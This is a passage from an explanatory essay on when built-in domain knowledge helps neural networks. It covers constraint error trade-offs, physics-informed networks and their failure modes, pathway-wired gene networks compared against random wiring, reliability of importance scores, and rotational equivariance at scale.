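More generally, if the constraint adds an approximation error of A, and the estimation error for n patients is c/n with the constraint and C/n without it, the constraint reduces total error only when n is below (C − c)/A. Halving A doubles this threshold.

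A constraint can help even where knowledge and data are both scarce, so it is too strong to say that constraints work only where one of them is abundant. The claim is plausible because abundant knowledge keeps A small, which makes a constraint safe. But abundant ordinary data makes an incomplete constraint worse relative to the free network. A hospital with a poor map and few patients can still gain. If A were 0.2, ten times larger, the constraint would help with data from up to 4,950 patients.

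The weakest part of the example is the free network's estimation error of 1000/n, because the number of weights is a poor guide to that error in large networks. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply to critics in a debate about language models and linguistics, points out that how a large network learns depends less on the hard limits of what it can represent than on its preferences within those limits. If such preferences cut the free network's error to 50/n, the crossover would fall from 49,500 patients to 2,000. The hospital therefore can't calculate the crossover from the number of weights. It would have to train both networks on increasing numbers of patients and find where their error curves meet.

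### When readability costs accuracy

The same reasoning applies to interpretability if people get it by restricting the choice of model. In *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020) suppose that someone has judged every model in a class to be interpretable or not, so they don't have to define the word. They compare the model that best fits the data in the whole class with the best-fitting interpretable model. The approximation error is at least as high for the interpretable models as for the whole class, but the largest possible gap between a model's error on the training data and on new data is no larger. Accuracy can therefore fall, stay the same or rise, depending on which effect is larger.

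The amount of data needed depends on the VC dimension of the class, which is the largest number of examples for which the class can reproduce every possible set of yes-or-no labels. Ten genes that are each either active or inactive have 1,024 combinations, so the class of all rules has a VC dimension of 1,024. The class of additive models with a threshold has a VC dimension of 11. The standard bound on the estimation error grows roughly with the square root of the VC dimension divided by the number of examples, so it is almost ten times higher for the unrestricted class. With a million patients, both bounds are fairly small, so the hospital would gain little from using an additive model and would lose accuracy if the genes interact. With 300 patients, the additive model could be more accurate even if the genes interact a little.

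A larger class can have lower estimation error than an interpretable one, as well as lower approximation error, if only the larger class contains a nearly perfect model. The estimation error of a class that contains such a model can shrink in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n, where n is the number of examples. Suppose an unrestricted class with a capacity of 1,000 contains such a model and an interpretable class with a capacity of 10 doesn't. Ignoring constants, the bounds on their estimation errors are 1000/n and √(10/n), which are equal at 100,000 examples. With more examples than that, the unrestricted class has the lower bound.

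Requiring a readable model can also make training harder, even when a perfect readable model exists. Dziugaite and colleagues use a textbook example of a rule with three parts joined by "or", where each part is a list of conditions joined by "and". For example, a doctor could read a rule that says a patient has the disease if gene 1 is active and gene 7 is not, or if genes 3 and 4 are both active, or if gene 9 is active. Under a standard assumption in computer science, no algorithm can reliably learn rules in this form in a reasonable time as the number of measurements grows. But every such rule is equivalent to a long list of three-way "or" conditions that must all hold, and an efficient algorithm can learn that longer form. With 100 measurements, there are (2 × 100)³, or 8 million, candidate conditions. A hospital can therefore find an accurate rule efficiently if it gives up the form that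 doctors can read. The longer form also needs more data, because the number of examples sufficient for learning grows with the cube of the number of measurements rather than in proportion to it.

This framework doesn't show how often accuracy suffers in practice. According to *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024), the trade-off arises when none of the accurate models is interpretable. Whether this happens depends on the problem. The analysis also requires that people judge which models are interpretable independently of the training data, so it wouldn't cover a hospital whose biologists made that judgment using the patient records in the training set.

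### Constraints on a model's explanations

Experts may not know the right form for a model but still know something about how it should respond. Pukdee, Sam and colleagues (2023) study this kind of knowledge in *Learning with Explanation Constraints*. For example, an expert might state that a change in gene 1 should affect the prediction more than an equal change in gene 2. The expert checks the statement on a sample of patients, whose diagnoses aren't needed for this step. Training then looks for a model that fits the available diagnoses and roughly obeys the statement.

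Pukdee and colleagues measure the size of a function class by its Rademacher complexity. If each of n patients is given a label by coin toss, some function in the class will match those labels best. The Rademacher complexity is how well the best function matches, averaged over many rounds of tossing. A class that can match coin tosses well can also match chance patterns in real data, so low complexity means less risk of overfitting. They prove that, with high probability, a model's error is at most the error of the best model that obeys the constraint, plus twice the Rademacher complexity of the restricted class, plus a term that shrinks as the number of labelled examples grows. Tightening the constraint lowers the complexity term but may raise the error of the best allowed model, because the best model overall may break the constraint.

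They also calculate the benefit for linear models and for networks with one hidden layer. For linear models whose weight vector has length at most B, the usual upper bound on complexity is B/√n. If an expert can state the direction of the weights to within an angle τ, and the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in many dimensions, the bound shrinks by a factor of about sin τ. When τ is 0.1 radians, or about six degrees, the bound is a tenth of its former size. Because the bound falls with the square root of n, the hospital could then reach the original bound with a hundredth of the labelled patients. The gain is harder to get for a network with one hidden layer, because the new bound grows with the number of hidden units. A network with ten times as many units needs an expert whose knowledge is ten times as precise.

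A lower upper bound doesn't prove that the actual error is lower, but the experiments suggest that it is. In one, Pukdee and colleagues classified Yelp reviews using rules such as "the word 'delicious' suggests a positive review". Although the rules were imperfect, their method was more accurate than the alternatives in most of the settings they tried, which differed in the number of labelled examples. In a test on artificial data, the advantage was clear when labels were few, but with enough labels a method that ignored the expert's knowledge did equally well, as in the crossover example.

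### Hard and soft constraints

Researchers call a restriction like a mask a hard constraint. They call a penalty in the loss a soft constraint, because the network can violate it, but doing so increases the loss.

The XOR example shows the difference between a hard and a soft constraint. Let z be 1 if the two genes are in the same state and −1 if they aren't, and let the model be f = 0.5 − cz. This is the best additive model when c = 0 and the true rule when c = 0.5. Its mean squared error is (0.5 − c)². A hard additive constraint fixes c at 0. A soft one adds a penalty λc² to the error, and the sum is lowest at c = 0.5/(1 + λ). The prediction error is then 0.25 × (λ/(1 + λ))², which is 0.0625 when λ is 1 and 0.2025 when λ is 9. As λ grows, the error approaches 0.25, the error under the hard constraint.

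These errors don't depend on the number of patients, because the loss averages over patients. If the loss adds up the patients' errors while the penalty keeps a fixed weight, the data count for more as they accumulate. With λ = 100, the error is 0.0625 for 100 patients and 0.000025 for 9,900. A soft constraint can guide the network when data are scarce and have little effect when data are plentiful, but only if its weight relative to the data falls as they accumulate. *Improving Deep Learning Models via Constraint-Based Domain Knowledge* warns that these weights are difficult to choose and can considerably affect the result.

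*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) argues for soft constraints in general. It says that restrictions on the function class are "not only unnecessary, they are arguably undesirable", because a model should be able to represent any solution that might describe the data, while preferring some solutions over others. Language models may work this way. *You Can't Fight in Here!* cites an experiment in which models had more trouble learning altered, "impossible" versions of English than English itself. But the linguists Rawski and Heinz doubt that the distinction between soft and hard constraints in learning makes sense.

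Unlike a hard constraint, a soft one encourages the readable form without guaranteeing it, a drawback for interpretability that this argument leaves out. If c ends up at 0.25, the hospital's model still contains an interaction, and a doctor who reads one curve per gene will misunderstand the model.

Noordijk and colleagues describe another arrangement, for systems that change over time. The model is dx/dt = f(x) + NN(x, t), where dx/dt is the rate at which the quantities x change, f contains the known biology and NN is a neural network that supplies whatever is missing. Because the network can in principle represent any correction, mistakes in f don't limit what the model can learn. But f explains only its own share of the prediction, and the network may be as hard to interpret as any other.

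### Physics-informed neural networks

The most thoroughly studied soft constraints come from physics. A physics-informed neural network, or PINN, solves a differential equation by using it as a loss. For example, the convection equation, ∂u/∂t + β ∂u/∂x = 0, describes a pattern u moving along a line at speed β without changing shape. The network takes a position x and a time t and returns an estimate of u. At many chosen values of x and t, called collocation points, the computer calculates the left-hand side of the equation from the slopes of the network's output. The result, called the residual, should be zero. The loss adds the average squared residual to the network's errors at the starting time and at the ends of the line. Training needs no measurements of the solution.

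In theory, a penalty like this can greatly reduce the data needed when measurements are also available. Doumèche, Bach and colleagues (2024), in *Physics-informed machine learning as a kernel method*, prove that for linear equations, the error of a suitable learning method with a physics penalty falls at least as fast as the standard rate as data is added, and faster when the physics is accurate enough. The simplest case in *Physics-informed machine learning* (2025) penalises any slope, which amounts to assuming that the function is constant. Brogat-Motte, Bona-Pellissier and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Learning Rates for Physics-Informed Kernel Methods*, give examples in which a correct constraint improves the rate from n^(−1/4) to as much as n^(−1/2), where n is the number of data points, so that halving the error takes as little as four times as much data instead of 16 times.

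These results concern kernel methods, which can compute the best fit directly. PINNs have to search for it, and the search can fail badly. Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks*, trained PINNs on the convection equation with a simple wave as the starting pattern. The exact solution is the same wave shifted along the line. The networks did well when the wave's speed, β, was low, but the relative error was 75% at β = 20 and 96% at β = 40.

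Krishnapriyan and colleagues then showed that the network could represent a good solution. They trained the same network first at a low speed, β, and raised β in steps, starting each time from the weights they had already found. The error fell to 1% at β = 20 and 5% at β = 40, so the approximation error must have been small. They concluded that the physics penalty made the loss hard to minimise. Giving the penalty less weight made the loss easier to minimise but produced solutions that violated the physical law. On a different equation, having the network predict one short time interval after another cut errors of 51–96% to between 1% and 3%.

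Researchers have since proposed other fixes, including new architectures, different ways of choosing the points, and storing numbers with 64 bits instead of 32. Andersen and Matsubara (2026), in *PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting*, attribute the failures to overfitting. They measured the residual both at and between the collocation points, and found that the failed networks satisfied the equation only at the points. If they are right, the failure is closer to estimation error than to optimisation error, and the collocation points correspond to the patients. As a test, they trained a 64-bit network on the wave equation with 144 interior points instead of the 10,201 that had worked before, and it failed. The same network succeeded when they added a penalty on how steeply the residual changes from place to place.

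With this penalty and 64-bit numbers, their error on the convection equation was about 0.0005%, using 800 points. The best earlier method in their comparison had an error of 0.6% with 10,403 points. The search can still fail, though. On another standard equation, the 32-bit network did equally badly at the points and between them, and switching to 64 bits fixed it. Neural networks may not be the best tool for such equations. *Physics-informed kernel learning* (Doumèche, Bach and colleagues, 2024) reports that its kernel method can beat PINNs on both accuracy and computing time.

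So the early failures show that the penalty in a soft constraint can spoil training even when the physical knowledge behind it is correct. They are not evidence that such knowledge limits what a network can represent.

### Wrong knowledge in the loss

When the built-in equation is wrong, a PINN's loss may not reveal the error, because it measures agreement with whatever equation the designers supplied. McShannon and Dietrich (2026), in *Parameter misspecification in physics-informed neural networks*, deliberately trained networks on equations with a wrong coefficient. In one test, on fluid in a box with a sliding lid, they changed the coefficient by between 5% and 100%. The predicted flow differed from the correct network's by 26–71%, but after an ordinary amount of training the losses were about the same. In some other tests the wrong equation gave a higher loss, but someone with only one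 trained network has no correct one to compare it with.

They therefore propose a check that needs only the trained network. The residual has the form A − νB, where ν is the coefficient, B is the quantity it multiplies and A is everything else. The check evaluates A and B at many points and finds the ν that makes the residual smallest, which is AᵀB/BᵀB. This recovers the coefficient used in training. For networks trained with a value of 150 for a quantity documented as 100, the check gave between 149 and 152. On another equation, it caught every error of 2% or more and raised a false alarm for 3 of 300 correct networks.

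The check can catch a misplaced decimal or a confusion of units, but finding out whether the documented value is true of the real fluid requires comparing the predictions with measurements. The check also works less well when knowledge is built into the network's architecture. In their last set of tests, McShannon and Dietrich used a wrong value in both the equation and the architecture, and they could not detect errors of up to 2%.

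## What happens when a network is wired from a database of gene pathways?

Databases such as Reactome, KEGG and the Gene Ontology group genes into pathways, which are sets of interacting molecules that carry out a task, such as checking DNA for damage before the cell divides. A visible neural network, also called a biologically informed neural network, takes its wiring from one of these databases. Each labelled hidden unit stands for a gene, pathway or process, and a mask removes every connection that the database doesn't list. If Claim B is right, these networks should run into trouble, because the databases are incomplete and most studies have few patients.

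### From a database to a network

Ma and colleagues introduced DCell in 2018, and later networks followed its approach. DCell predicts how well yeast grows after researchers delete some of its genes, and its wiring follows the Gene Ontology, a catalogue that links narrow biological terms to broader ones. *Deep GONet*, which describes a later network based on the same catalogue, reports 11,991 terms on 19 levels for biological processes alone. *Incorporating biological structure into machine learning models in biomedicine* (Crawford and Greene, 2020) reports that DCell predicted about as well as an unconstrained network. It was also easier to interpret, because a strong response in the units for one part of the cell suggests that the deletion affects that part.

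Crawford and Greene also describe a less successful case, DeepGO, which used the Gene Ontology's hierarchy to predict protein functions. Its developers later got better results from a network that ignored the hierarchy. But the newer method also compared each protein with known ones, so the hierarchy may not have been what limited DeepGO.

P-NET is the most closely studied network of this kind. Elmarakeby, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Biologically informed deep neural network for prostate cancer discovery*, built it to tell from a prostate tumour's DNA whether it is a primary tumour or a treatment-resistant metastatic one. Each gene has its own unit, which receives only three numbers, describing the gene's mutations, extra copies and lost copies. That unit connects only to the pathways in which Reactome lists the gene, and each pathway's unit connects only to the broader pathways that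 contain it. For example, the unit for cell-cycle checkpoints feeds the unit for the cell cycle. The network has five layers of pathways, drawn from a set of 3,007.

Some branches of Reactome are deeper than others, so turning the database into layers takes some improvisation. In *Visible neural networks for multi-omics integration*, a review of 86 papers, Selby, Jakhmola and colleagues (2025) explain that P-NET starts from the broadest processes, adds their component pathways layer by layer, and fills gaps in the shorter branches with dummy units. Each dummy unit applies a nonlinear function, so it alters the signal it passes on. DrugCell, a successor to DCell that predicts how cancer cells respond to drugs, avoids this by letting connections skip layers.

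The mask leaves P-NET with about 71,000 weights. A fully connected network with the same units would have more than 270 million, or roughly 330,000 for every tumour in the training set. Elmarakeby and colleagues used 1,013 tumours, 680 of them primary and 333 metastatic. Their main measure was the AUC, the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen metastatic tumour a higher score than a randomly chosen primary one. P-NET's AUC was 0.93, compared with 0.5 for guessing. It classified 83% of the tumours correctly, while calling every tumour primary would have been correct for 67%. On two outside collections, it correctly classified 73% of primary tumours and 80% of metastatic ones. Patients whose primary tumours it misclassified as metastatic were more likely to have signs of the cancer returning.

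P-NET did better than logistic regression, decision trees and support vector machines. It also had a higher average AUC than a fully connected network with the same number of weights at every training set size. This difference was statistically significant only with up to 500 tumours, as one would expect if the constraint matters most when examples are scarce.

### Random wiring

The comparison with a fully connected network can't show that the biology helped, because P-NET is also sparse, meaning that most possible connections are missing, and sparsity alone can reduce overfitting. A better control has the same number of connections, assigned at random. If the randomly wired network does equally well, the biological knowledge isn't what improves the predictions.

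Verplaetse, Passemiers and colleagues (2023) ran this control on inflammatory bowel disease in *Large sample size and nonlinear sparse models outline epistatic effects*, using DNA from 3,318 patients and 480 people without the disease. For each of 23,177 genes, they counted variants of 16 types and used the same small network to turn the counts into one number. In the biological version, that number went to a unit representing one of the gene's KEGG pathways. But about two thirds of the genes (15,219) had no KEGG pathway, so the researchers connected them all to a single dummy unit.

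| Model | AUC | Adjustable numbers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Additive model of individual variants | 0.728 | 1,734,301 |
| Network with no pathway layer | 0.753 | 24,379 |
| KEGG wiring | 0.758 | 25,503 |
| Random wiring | 0.759 | 25,503 |
| Random wiring, a quarter of genes left out | 0.760 | 19,708 |
| Fully connected layer | 0.743 | 6,515,063 |

KEGG and random wiring did equally well, since the differences between them are far smaller than the variation between repeated runs. Verplaetse and colleagues concluded that the degree of sparsity matters more than which genes connect to which units. They got their best result on this task, an AUC of 0.776, by averaging the predictions of 100 randomly wired networks. This ensemble was also one of the least interpretable models, because its random wiring has no biological meaning.

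Verplaetse and colleagues also tested whether the constraint kept the network from learning anything useful. Because each gene feeds only one pathway unit, the KEGG network can't represent an XOR pattern, in which two gene variants are each harmful alone but harmless together. They built two other biologically wired networks that could. These had AUCs of 0.756 and 0.729, so the extra flexibility didn't help. Either such patterns play little part in this disease or detecting them would require data from more people.

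Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues (2025), in *Sparsity is All You Need*, applied the same control to 15 published models, running each version 20 times. Random wiring did significantly better in three models, and they found no significant difference in the other twelve. To check that they hadn't drawn a lucky random wiring, they tried 30 random wirings on five of the models and got similar results. They also varied the sparsity of those five from 60% to 99%. Two of them predicted significantly better at a different sparsity from the one set by the pathway database.

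But P-NET gave the opposite result. In *Reusability report*, Pedersen, Tesileanu and colleagues (2023) reproduced its published accuracy, then shuffled its masks while keeping the same number of weights. They trained each version from 30 random starting points. The shuffled networks did significantly worse on a measure that combines the share of flagged tumours that are really metastatic with the share of metastatic tumours that are flagged. Pedersen and colleagues concluded that the information in Reactome is important to P-NET's accuracy.

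### Why the controls disagree

Sample size doesn't explain the disagreement very well. Pedersen and colleagues trained on 807 tumours, while the bowel disease study trained on about 2,500 people at a time. Real and shuffled wiring have the same number of weights, so their estimation errors should be roughly similar. Any advantage of the real wiring should therefore come from a lower approximation error, which should be easier to see with more data, yet the larger study found no advantage.

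The quality of the map is a more plausible reason. Two thirds of the genes in the KEGG network shared a dummy unit, so the network used rather little of KEGG's information. For each remaining gene, the researchers kept only one pathway, picked at random. Using all the documented links didn't help, but those links added nothing about the unmapped genes. P-NET deals with cancer, where several of the important genes, such as TP53 and AR, are already famous, and Reactome probably describes the pathways around them fairly well.

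The pathway layer could also add little in the bowel disease study. A network without one already had an AUC of 0.753, so even perfect wiring could have helped only if the disease involved interactions that could be detected in the data. P-NET passes information through several layers of pathways, so there are more places where wiring errors could reduce its accuracy. However, Pedersen and colleagues found that it did about as well with two hidden layers as with six, so the upper levels of the hierarchy seem to contribute little to its accuracy.

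The shuffling method could matter too. In a network with several masked layers, a shuffle can keep the total number of connections while leaving some units with almost none, which may block the path from certain genes to the output. The shuffled P-NET would then do worse partly because it was badly connected. Caranzano and colleagues tried to preserve the structure of each network as well as its sparsity.

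The P-NET test set had only 102 tumours, which also limits how far the result can be trusted. The 30 runs show how much the results depend on the starting weights, but not how much they would change with other patients. Verplaetse and colleagues, by contrast, repeated their comparison over ten different divisions of the data.

The evidence that pathway knowledge improves accuracy is weak, and the evidence that sparsity does is much better. Selby and colleagues view pathway knowledge more favorably, citing the P-NET result, but their survey shows that researchers seldom make the comparisons needed to settle the question. Researchers compared a biologically wired network with neural networks lacking such wiring in 54 of the 86 papers, and with other biologically wired models in only 22. The 54 include comparisons with fully connected networks, which can't separate the effect of biology from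 that of sparsity. DrugCell is a useful exception, because its developers compared it with an ordinary network of the same depth and sparsity. They found broadly similar performance.

These results weigh against claim B, but they also raise doubts about the database. An incomplete map didn't reduce accuracy in the bowel disease study, where the KEGG network slightly outperformed a fully connected one with 250 times as many adjustable numbers. A hospital with a few thousand patients could therefore wire its network by pathway to make it readable without expecting to lose accuracy, though good predictions wouldn't be evidence that the map is right.

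### Genomic prediction in crops

One study lets us compare patchy knowledge with complete knowledge. Plant breeders want to predict a plant's traits from its DNA so that they can choose seeds without growing every plant in a field. Kontolati, Gladstone and colleagues (2026) designed a network for this purpose in *Biology‐informed neural networks learn nonlinear representations from omics data*, a study with authors from the seed and pesticide business Bayer Crop Science.

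The researchers tested the network on flowering times in 693 lines of maize. They used measurements of gene activity, rather than a pathway database, to choose about 1,000 genes relevant to each trait, and then connected each gene only to the DNA markers associated with its activity. The finished network needs only DNA to make a prediction, which helps because breeders don't usually have measurements of gene activity for new plants.

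Kontolati and colleagues trained the network on a fifth of the lines, about 139, and tested it on the rest. It ranked plants more accurately than GBLUP, a standard linear method, over all the lines together and within most of the seven subpopulations. The overall advantage was statistically significant, but the p-value of about 0.000002 probably overstates the certainty because the comparisons reuse the same 693 lines. GBLUP also learned only from DNA, so some of the gain may come from the network's additional measurements rather than its structure. Still, linear methods have been hard to beat in plant breeding, and a gain with so few training examples is encouraging.

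Kontolati and colleagues also created a case in which the knowledge was complete. They generated artificial data from equations describing how shoots branch, in which 1,600 genes affected four substances, including sucrose and the hormone auxin, that together determined when a bud would grow. They then wired a network to match and added a soft constraint to its loss. It had a substantially lower prediction error than conventional neural networks and correctly identified the most important nonlinear pathway. The constraint therefore worked in the favourable case in claim B, where knowledge is abundant, but in real biology the equations are not given.

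### How far to trust the pathway scores

A network may predict well even if its units' labels mean little. A unit wired to a pathway's genes is named after that pathway, but ordinary training doesn't require the unit's value to match the pathway's activity in the cell. Caranzano and colleagues suggest that the units may hold superposed representations, which mix several unrelated signals. The maize study gives some evidence that labels can be meaningful. Kontolati and colleagues found that the internal values their predictions were most sensitive to correlated with the corresponding laboratory measurements, although they hadn't trained the network to match those measurements.

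The wiring doesn't show which pathways matter most. To find out, researchers need a post-hoc explanation even for a network that is interpretable by design, as Wysocka, Wysocki and colleagues (2023) point out in *A systematic review of biologically-informed deep learning models for cancer*. P-NET uses DeepLIFT, which takes the difference between the network's output for each tumour and a reference output, and divides it among the units in a layer. A unit's importance score is the sum of its shares over many tumours.

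In *Knowledge-primed neural networks enable biologically interpretable deep learning on single-cell sequencing data*, Fortelny and Bock (2020) had already found that scores of this kind were hard to reproduce and depended on how well connected a unit was. In *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*, Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023) checked whether P-NET had the same problems by retraining it 50 times, changing only the random starting weights. The networks predicted about equally well, and many scores stayed similar, but others changed considerably. In each of the top two layers, the unit that ranked first in the published network came second in the retrained ones. Another model, DTox, was much less stable. The correlation between the scores from two training runs could be as high as 0.98 or as low as −0.98, so one run could almost reverse the ranking from another.

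Averaging over many runs corrects for this randomness but not for bias from the wiring. A pathway connected to many genes receives more information than one connected to a few, so it can get a high score whatever the disease. To measure this bias, Esser-Skala and Fortelny trained P-NET on artificial data in which every input predicted the answer perfectly. Although all the genes were equally informative, some units consistently scored higher than others. They also shuffled the diagnoses among the real patients, which removed any real link between genes and diagnosis. The scores were again reproducible and had a correlation of 0.48 with the scores from the real diagnoses.

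P-NET already corrects for units with very many direct connections, but the bias remained because it depends on paths through the whole network. Esser-Skala and Fortelny therefore compared each unit's real score with its score under shuffled diagnoses. The gene AR still stood out, which makes sense because AR responds to the hormones that drive prostate cancer. TP53's score was no higher than the wiring alone would produce, which doesn't rule out a role in the disease.

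They tested the correction by training P-NET on lung, breast, colorectal and prostate cancer. Before correction, the scores for different cancers correlated at 0.55 to 0.83, which suggests that much of the explanation would have been the same for any of these cancers. Afterwards, the correlations ranged from −0.02 to 0.47. Such checks were rare. Esser-Skala and Fortelny reviewed 25 biologically wired models and found only one study that had trained repeated copies of its model and only one that had used shuffled labels to check its explanations.

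*Expanding P-NET, a multi-purpose biologically informed deep learning framework* (2026) reports that a new version of P-NET has more stable importance scores than other deep models. Both findings could be right, since P-NET can be more stable than the others and still give a misleading ranking after a single run.

Two biologically informed networks can also make different predictions for the same patient. Pedersen and colleagues compared P-NET with a graph neural network, which passes information between linked genes, using links from a map of gene interactions in particular tissues. The graph network performed only slightly worse overall, but the two models' predicted probabilities differed by at least 10% for 50 of the 102 test patients. Random starting weights don't explain these differences. However, the networks used different databases and architectures, so the comparison can't show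 how much each contributed.

### Extra units without labels

Some designers try to make up for gaps in the database by adding unlabelled units, which have no assigned biological meaning. Selby and colleagues count 35 models with ordinary, fully connected hidden layers alongside their biological ones, and four that put unlabelled units in the same layer as labelled ones. In the hospital's network, an unlabelled unit beside the pathway units could take input from every gene. A gene missing from the database could then affect the prediction, and the network could learn interactions between genes that share no known pathway.

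Adding unlabelled units would reduce the approximation error, but a doctor could no longer explain the whole prediction by naming pathways. If most of the useful information went through the unlabelled units, the pathway scores might look sensible but describe only a minor part of the calculation. Fully connected layers placed after the pathways do less harm to readability, because all the information passes through named units first. However, they make it harder to see how the network combines those units. Kontolati and colleagues use a related compromise, with small, fully connected networks inside each biological unit and restricted connections between units, so people can follow which genes contribute but not exactly how.

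It isn't clear how much these additions improve accuracy. Selby and colleagues describe one study in which networks with two extra layers were the best at grouping similar cells, and another in which extra layers made predictions worse, apparently because of overfitting. They note that many papers don't explain the choice of design.

### Finding unknown biology

Elmarakeby and colleagues wanted to use P-NET for discovery as well as prediction, and their best example is MDM4. This gene was known to suppress TP53, but its role in treatment-resistant prostate cancer was unclear. P-NET ranked it highly, and when the researchers disabled it in four prostate cancer cell lines, cell viability fell by about 50–80%. MDM4 also kept a positive score after Esser-Skala and Fortelny's correction, so the wiring doesn't seem to explain its high rank.

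That finding is real, but it concerns a gene that Reactome already contained. P-NET can show that a known pathway matters in an unexpected disease, but not that a gene belongs to a pathway if the database doesn't list it there, because the mask fixes that weight at zero. A gene missing from the network can't get a score at all. These are the gaps biologists would most like help with. The wiring may not be necessary for finding important genes either. In one comparison by Caranzano and colleagues, 21 of a pathway-wired network's top 100 features were already linked to tumours, compared with 20 for its randomly wired counterpart.

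Pathway-expansion methods try to get around the restriction. Selby and colleagues describe PathExpSurv, which first trains a network using only documented connections, then adds the missing ones and continues training with a penalty on the weights. If a new connection between a gene and a pathway keeps a substantial weight despite the penalty, the gene may belong to that pathway. In principle, this answers the objection, because the database becomes a starting point that training can revise.

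In practice, a surviving connection is only a candidate. If two genes usually rise and fall together, the method may connect the wrong one, and a different random start may favor a different gene. In the bowel disease study, Verplaetse and colleagues tried two methods of learning the connections from the data, and both predicted less well than random wiring. They suspect that choosing the connections gave the network another way to overfit. Selby and colleagues say that only a few studies have tried to discover new biological relationships with these networks.

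Removing false connections may be easier than finding missing ones. Nordenstorm, Baghdassarian and colleagues (2026), in *Biologically informed neural network models are robust to spurious interactions via self-pruning*, added false links to a network's biological map. According to Kontolati and colleagues' summary, training gave these links negligible weights as long as the penalty on large weights was strong enough. This gives designers a reason to include connections they are unsure about, because training can shrink the weight of a false link but can't restore a real link that the mask has removed.

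## Does built-in physical symmetry still help when data and compute are plentiful?

A map of gene pathways leaves things out, so a network built from one may lack connections it needs. Some physical knowledge is much more reliable, such as the rule that an isolated molecule's energy doesn't depend on which way the molecule is facing. Building that rule into a network excludes only wrong functions, so the rule itself adds no approximation error. But with enough examples, an unconstrained network might learn the rule anyway, and the constrained one may be slower or harder to train.

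### Equivariance

Suppose a chemist wants to predict the forces in a molecule with one atom at (0, 0, 0) and another at (1, 0, 0). The bond between them is stretched, so a force of (−2, 0, 0) pulls the second atom toward the first. If the chemist gives the molecule a quarter turn, the second atom moves to (0, 1, 0) and the force on it turns too, becoming (0, −2, 0).

A function f is equivariant to a set of transformations, such as all rotations, if f(g·x) = g·f(x) for every input x and every transformation g in the set. If x is a molecule and f(x) is the predicted forces, this means that rotating the molecule and then predicting the forces gives the same result as predicting the forces and then rotating them. Rotating the molecule doesn't change its energy, so the rule for energy is f(g·x) = f(x), a special case called invariance.

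An ordinary network that receives raw coordinates might predict (−2, 0, 0) for the first orientation and (0.1, −1.8, 0) for the second. Designers can prevent this inconsistency by giving the network only distances and angles, which don't change when the molecule turns. They can also let the hidden layers store vectors that turn with the molecule, and allow only operations that preserve this behaviour. For example, a layer can multiply a vector by a number that depends on distances, but it must not apply a ReLU to the vector's first coordinate, because the result would depend on the choice of axes.

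Data augmentation supplies the same knowledge without changing the architecture. It rotates each molecule at random during training and applies the same rotation to the correct forces. By training on many orientations, the network may learn the symmetry, though only approximately.

### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument against building in domain knowledge is the computer scientist Richard Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". According to the summary in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, 2025), attempts to encode such knowledge explicitly often lose to general methods in the long run, because large enough models can learn it themselves. General methods may even find more flexible solutions than designers would have thought of.

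One argument for building in an exact symmetry is that, unlike an expert's rule of thumb, it rules out no correct answers. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?*, describe learning as narrowing down a set of candidate functions. An equivariant network starts with a smaller set that still contains the right answer, so it may need fewer training steps even if examples are unlimited.

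A symmetry itself excludes only wrong functions, but an architecture that enforces it usually restricts the network in other ways too, and those restrictions can exclude some correct functions. Qu, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *A recipe for scalable attention-based MLIPs*, point out that one common design describes directions with a fixed set of smooth patterns, called spherical harmonics. It can't represent a very sharp dependence on angle, such as the narrow cone of directions in which a hydrogen bond forms, unless the designers add more patterns.

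### Simulating colliding objects

Brehmer and colleagues tested whether built-in symmetry, or equivariance, still helps at scale by simulating scenes in which 3 to 10 rigid objects fall and collide. Each object is a mesh of triangles, and a scene has about 5,500 triangles on average. The network receives the scene at two moments and predicts the position of every triangle corner at the next. Rotating the whole scene, including the direction of gravity, rotates the correct answer in the same way. The researchers could generate as much data as they wanted, and made 400,000 sequences.

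They compared a standard transformer with the Geometric Algebra Transformer, which has a similar structure but is equivariant to rotations, translations and reflections. Both networks had other knowledge built in. Both ignored the order in which the triangles were listed, and both had to move each object as a rigid whole, a restriction that had improved performance substantially in early trials. The experiment therefore tests whether adding equivariance to these constraints helps, not whether constraints help at all.

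The researchers measured compute in FLOPs, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, and tested budgets from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹. For each budget they tried several trade-offs between a larger network and longer training. The best loss at each budget followed a power law, L = F/C^γ, where C is the compute and F and γ are fitted constants. The exponent γ was 0.268 for the standard transformer and 0.236 for the equivariant one, which is within the margin of error. However, F was only 0.14 for the equivariant transformer, compared with 1.03 for the standard one, and the equivariant transformer's loss was about half the standard one's at every budget tested.

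That is a large advantage, because loss falls slowly as compute grows. With an exponent of 0.268, the standard transformer needs about 13 times as much compute (2^(1/0.268)) to halve its loss. If the two fitted curves continued to hold, they would meet at around 10²⁷ FLOPs, 100 million times the largest compute budget in the study. But the exponents are too uncertain to tell whether the curves would meet at all.

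However, these are nominal FLOPs, which Brehmer and colleagues calculated from the architecture, and they can misrepresent actual training time. The equivariant network performs many small operations that keep the hardware less busy. The researchers report that two models with the same nominal FLOPs could differ in training time by as much as a factor of ten, which could cancel most of a thirteenfold saving. They expect better software to reduce the difference, but a laboratory using existing software might gain little from choosing the equivariant network.

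In a second set of experiments, they fixed the budget at 10¹⁸ FLOPs and varied the number of unique tokens, here mesh triangles, from 2 million to 200 billion. With little data, the equivariant network was far better than the standard transformer. Data augmentation largely closed this gap when training went through the same examples thousands of times. When training used each example only once, augmentation made no difference and the equivariant network was still ahead. So augmentation made up for a shortage of examples but not for the standard transformer's need for more compute.

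The study tested two networks on one task, and its largest compute budget was about a millionth of what developers then used to train the largest language models.

### From AlphaFold 2 to SimpleFold

Developers of protein-folding systems have moved away from specialised geometry. AlphaFold 2 (2021) predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence. It keeps a representation for every pair of amino acids and updates these representations in triangles, each formed by three amino acids. In *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, the philosopher Kieval (2026) cites it as an example of a theoretically informed constraint, because its layers require the estimated distances to satisfy the triangle inequality, the rule that the distance from A to C can't be greater than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C.

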